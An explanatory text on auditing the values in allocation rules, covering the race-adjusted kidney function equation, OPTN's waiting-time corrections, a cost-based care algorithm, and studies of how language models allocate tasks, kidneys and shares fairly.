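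## Checking which values an allocation rule applies

Many allocation rules have no published weight or threshold to compare, because their makers fitted them to past data instead of writing down a formula. Outsiders can still test such a rule by giving it cases and studying the results. Written formulas are worth testing the same way, because they can apply values their makers never intended.

### Four checks

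The simplest check is to run two cases that differ in one feature and see whether the result changes. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does this with ten language models that sort children in an emergency department by urgency. The researchers vary details such as how the child arrived and whether the child has visited before. They count shifts towards less urgent and more urgent care separately, which makes sense because making a very ill child wait is usually the worse mistake. The test pairs for naming a fairness concern, such as the one about curing people in one town or two, work the same way.

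Comparing a pair of cases can show that a feature affects the allocation, but not whether it should. For example, a rule might reasonably take arrival by ambulance into account, because it may be good evidence that a child is seriously ill.

A rule can also ignore a trait and still disadvantage the people who have it, so the next check is to compare results by group across a whole population. The size of the gap alone can mislead, as Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) show in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*. One model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first is equal, but under the second, four people gain at least 12.5% and the fifth loses 2.5%. They would use a social welfare function to compare the models instead.

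The weight given to equality can change the verdict. In Atkinson's formula, where ε sets that weight, the equal model ranks higher only if ε is above about 65, so almost any planner would choose the other one. For aneurysm screening, the verdict flipped at about 10, which is within the range of survey estimates.

A learned rule has no ε to adjust, but we can vary the cases it decides. Suppose a treatment could give one extra year to someone who would otherwise live to 60, or a longer extension to someone who would otherwise live to 80. If the rule switches to the second person once their gain passes 1.8 years, its choices match an ε of 2. If it never switches, however large the gain, its ε is about 8.5 or more, because at those values the formula ranks the first person's extra year above any extension of the second person's life. This pair alone can't show whether the rule gives the first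 person absolute priority.

Finally, we need to check whether each input measures what it stands for, preferably by comparing it with a direct measurement. A rule that gives the right weight to sickness will still fail if its measure of sickness is wrong.

### A faulty measure of kidney function

American doctors used a faulty measure of this kind for about two decades. The glomerular filtration rate is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly takes an injected tracer and timed urine samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, together with the patient's age and sex. An equation published in 1999 also included whether the patient was Black. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes the reason given at the time, that Black people have more muscle on average, and calls it a misconception.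 According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the adjustment raised Black patients' estimates by 21.2% in that equation and by 15.9% in its successor.

A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start earning waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 millilitres a minute. Suppose two patients, one Black and one white, have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the newer equation without the race term puts both at 18. The white patient qualifies, but the race term raises the Black patient's estimate to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so that patient earns no waiting time until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.3.

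Paired cases would immediately reveal this difference, but they would also reveal the adjustments for age and sex. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) tested whether the race adjustment was a mistake by comparing estimates with direct measurements in 311 Black adults with chronic kidney disease, in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*.

| Measured filtration rate | Average error with the race adjustment | Average error without it |
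|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| 20 to 25 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
| 25 to 30 | +2.8 | −1.4 |
| 30 to 35 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| 35 to 40 | +3.7 | −1.9 |
| 40 to 45 | −0.1 | −5.9 |

The adjustment made the estimates worse near the threshold of 20, where they determined whether patients could start earning waiting time, and improved them only for patients well above it. Part of this pattern may be a statistical effect, because direct measurements also contain errors, and grouping patients by them tends to make almost any estimate look too high at the bottom and too low at the top. But the adjusted equation was also off by more overall, 3.1 compared with 1.7 without the adjustment.

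Removing race does not guarantee accuracy either. An equation with no race term that used a different blood marker, cystatin C, overestimated by 5.6.

Zelnick and colleagues also followed 1,616 Black patients over time. The median time to fall below 20 was 13.9 years with the race adjustment and 12.0 years without it, a delay of 1.9 years.

### Restoring the lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant lists, banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. The ban did not restore waiting time that candidates had already lost, so in January 2023 OPTN began requiring transplant programmes to review their lists and submit corrections within a year. Under OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, a Black candidate qualifies for a correction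 if a past estimate was above 20 but would have been 20 or less without the race term. The candidate's waiting time is changed to start from the date of that estimate.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's results among 181,314 candidates. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 people had waiting time restored between January 2023 and June 2025. The median was 1.7 years, close to the delay Zelnick and colleagues estimated. The average was 2.4 years, for a total of 51,061, so some people must have regained far more than the median. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, followed by a decline of 0.10 per 1,000 each month.

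Transplants fell at the same pace among other candidates, so the decline seems more likely to come from a cause that affected everyone than from the benefit wearing off. Even if the policy were responsible, the decline would take more than four years to cancel the initial gain.

Moving some people up a waiting list moves others down. If the number of kidneys had stayed fixed, an extra 5.3 transplants per 1,000 for Black candidates, who made up 31% of the group, would have meant roughly 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for everyone else. The researchers estimated 0.6 more per 1,000 for the others, which was not a significant change. This is reassuring, though it doesn't rule out a small loss. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) had earlier analysed the policy's first 14 months in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. They also found more transplants among Black candidates,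 but no apparent difference between Black and other candidates in deaths on the list.

The correction reaches only people who got onto a list, so it does not help someone whose doctor never referred them because their kidneys looked healthy enough. Even for people on a list, it depended on how well programmes carried it out. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the following year, and Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* notes that transplant centres varied in how consistently they used the correction.

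### Cost as a stand-in for need

Checking for race among the inputs would have caught the kidney equation, but not the best-known earlier case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score.

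Patients with scores at the 97th percentile or above entered the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they would need. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, because they received less care.

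Anyone who checked only costs would have judged the algorithm fair. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to incur average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so the score predicted spending about equally well for both. To compare groups, the tester therefore has to choose an outcome that people have reason to care about.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which could not be known in advance. When the researchers trained new algorithms, the group selected by predicted total costs was 14.1% Black, and the group selected by predicted active chronic conditions was 26.7% Black.

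Neither algorithm contained a term for fairness. Changing the prediction target nearly doubled the Black share, but predicting illness is also a choice of values because it gives priority to the sickest. That does the most good only if the sickest benefit most from the programme, and the health systems assumed that they do. A manager who mainly wanted to save money would have had some reason to predict costs, though avoidable costs would have been a better target than total costs.

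### Language models running a small economy

Nobody can read a large language model's inequality aversion directly from its internals, so researchers have to infer its values from its choices. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had each of 20 models assign questions, over about 100 rounds, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. They measured efficiency as the number of correct answers relative to their cost. Fairness was one minus the Gini index of how many tasks each recipient got, so a model would score 0.5 if it split all the work equally among six recipients and gave the other six none. The combined score is the product of the two measures, averaged over 63 sets of tasks.

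The researchers also tested some simple rules. The table shows four of the models and three of the rules.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
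| Rule: choose among the best performers so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but "strong" seems wrong. The models do lean that way, since all 20 were less equal and more efficient than random choice. However, a determined utilitarian would have come close to the 122 that the best-performers rule achieved, and no model got past 70. Grok-4 was both less equal and less efficient than a rule that gives the next task to whoever has had the fewest.

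Poor judgement explains at least some of the inequality. Shi and colleagues found that several leading chat models relied heavily on each recipient's initial ratings and too little on how well the recipients then did. The researchers also kept only the three most recent turns of history in the prompt, which probably made this worse. An allocator that keeps favouring the wrong recipients produces an unequal result without valuing efficiency over equality.

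The measure of welfare is also doubtful. It counts tasks as benefits, which makes sense for people who need paid work, but it is unclear how a small language model would benefit from another maths problem.

The instructions also changed the results. Threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered efficiency by about 6. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. A modeller who wanted to measure the weight such a system places on equality would have to specify the prompt first.

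### Choosing who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 the more familiar problem of choosing which of two patients should receive a single kidney. They compared the models' choices with those of people who had answered the same questions in earlier research. The team, led by Hadi Hosseini, presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing.

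When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed with the majority less about patients with dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants.

The differences grew when the traits conflicted. In one experiment, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. The 289 human participants, like the DeepSeek models, generally put age first, but they could favour an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of skin cancer.

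Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to a strict ranking of values, in which no amount of a lower-ranked value can make up for a higher-ranked one. That may be right, but each trait had only two levels, and the two ages were 40 years apart, so a model with a large but finite weight on age would make the same choices. Pairing a 30-year-old with a 35-year-old, and then widening the gap, would show whether the model's choice ever changes.

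The models leaned somewhat towards efficiency here too. In cases that had divided people in earlier studies, the models gave more weight to the years a patient would gain and to how much the patient would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time already spent waiting.

When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, people chose it much more often than the models, which hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference overall. In ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026), Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin because they don't want to accept agency. Someone who tosses a coin to avoid responsibility isn't necessarily trying to give both patients a fair chance, so the result doesn't clearly show that the models lack fairness.

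The models were also more consistent than people. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from the models the researchers list. We should expect some of this difference when one model is asked the same questions 60 times and compared with a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that this is the relevant comparison because a hospital would use one model repeatedly. Consistency is normally good in an allocation rule, because patients with the same claims should get the same treatment. The worry is that if many hospitals used the same model, the same type of patient would lose every time, whereas a weighted lottery would give that patient some chance.

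Training on human choices helped only up to a point. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested the models on ten further decisions per person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, while a decision tree, a much simpler method whose steps a person can usually inspect, reached 78%. When the coin was available, the trained models learned to use it, but in more than 60% of the cases where they used it, the person had not. They also failed to use it in over three quarters of the cases where the person had.

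### When models do choose at random

Some of the same researchers then found almost the opposite. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who needed the same treatment, one of whom had drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly. When asked how responsible that patient was for the behaviour, on a five-point scale, the models averaged 4.43 and people 4.42. Most people then gave the treatment to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random.

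Drinking decided the choice for some models in the first study, but models in the second mostly rejected it as a factor. The second study used different models, which may explain part of the change, but the wording probably matters too. Drinking was one item in a short profile in the first study, whereas the second study's scenario stated that one patient had got the treatment because of the other's behaviour, which makes the possible unfairness hard to miss. Hosseini and colleagues got similar results when they asked each question separately, so the earlier questions about blame don't seem to explain the difference.

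The lean towards efficiency isn't universal either. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), 11 models chose between four principles of medical ethics, and all of them chose justice most often, with win rates of 57% to 70%. They usually took justice to mean equal distribution rather than giving more to patients in greater need. This is hard to reconcile with the lopsided distributions of work in Shi and colleagues' simulation, although the tasks were very different. A model may favour equality when asked about principles but still distribute things unequally when carrying out a task.

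### Judging one's own share

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (September 2026) gave models a different role in *Fair Like Us?*. They told each model it was one of four people, usually pirates, dividing ten items, and asked it to judge its own share. They compared seven models with 150 people, using 1,500 answers per model. The models matched the corresponding person's answer between 55% and 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

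Most of the models were stricter than people. They usually accepted a division if it was envy-free, meaning that they valued no other pirate's items above their own. They were much less willing to accept divisions that met only the weaker standards, which are often the best available when the items can't be split. When a swap could benefit both sides, the models made one over 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. This is another preference for efficiency, but most models never made a swap that helped someone else at their own expense, and some people did.

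We can infer little directly from these results about how a model would divide a supply of kidneys between strangers, because the models had a stake in the answer. The results are more useful for showing how the wording of a question affects a model's reasoning. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total, or whether they envied anyone. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered what they would gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A designer who changes the question can therefore change the standard of fairness without meaning to.

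### From hypothetical choices to a system in use

A model's answer to a hypothetical case is evidence of how that version of the model responds to that prompt. It is better evidence of the model's values if it stays the same when someone rewords the question, swaps the patients' positions or changes the format. People's answers also depend on how a question is asked, as Ubel's surveys showed. In Han and colleagues' data, people judged a share acceptable in 73% of answers, but kept it in only 31% when they could swap. A written formula has the advantage that its ε stays the same however a doctor phrases the request.

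Even a stable answer might not predict what happens in a hospital. The hypothetical patients are described by a few accurate facts, whereas a working system relies on records that may be wrong. If a record contains a race-adjusted kidney function estimate of 20.9, a model that applies the right fairness criteria will still treat the patient as healthier than they are.

People also decide how to use a model's output. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, so the doctors' judgement corrected very little of the bias. A hospital that relies on doctors to overrule an unfair model should check whether they do so.

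The best test is therefore to run the four checks on the whole system, with its real instructions and records, and to keep comparing results by group once it is in use. Han and colleagues suggest asking a model to report the criterion behind each recommendation. That would help if the report is accurate, which can be tested with paired cases. If a model reports that it put the sickest patient first, but changes its choice when only the patients' ages change, it was using some other criterion.

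A hospital could also have the model extract the facts from patients' records and use a written formula to rank the patients. Anyone could then see the formula's weights and argue about them. The model might still misread some groups' records more often than others', so the hospital would need to check a sample of the extracted facts against the original records.
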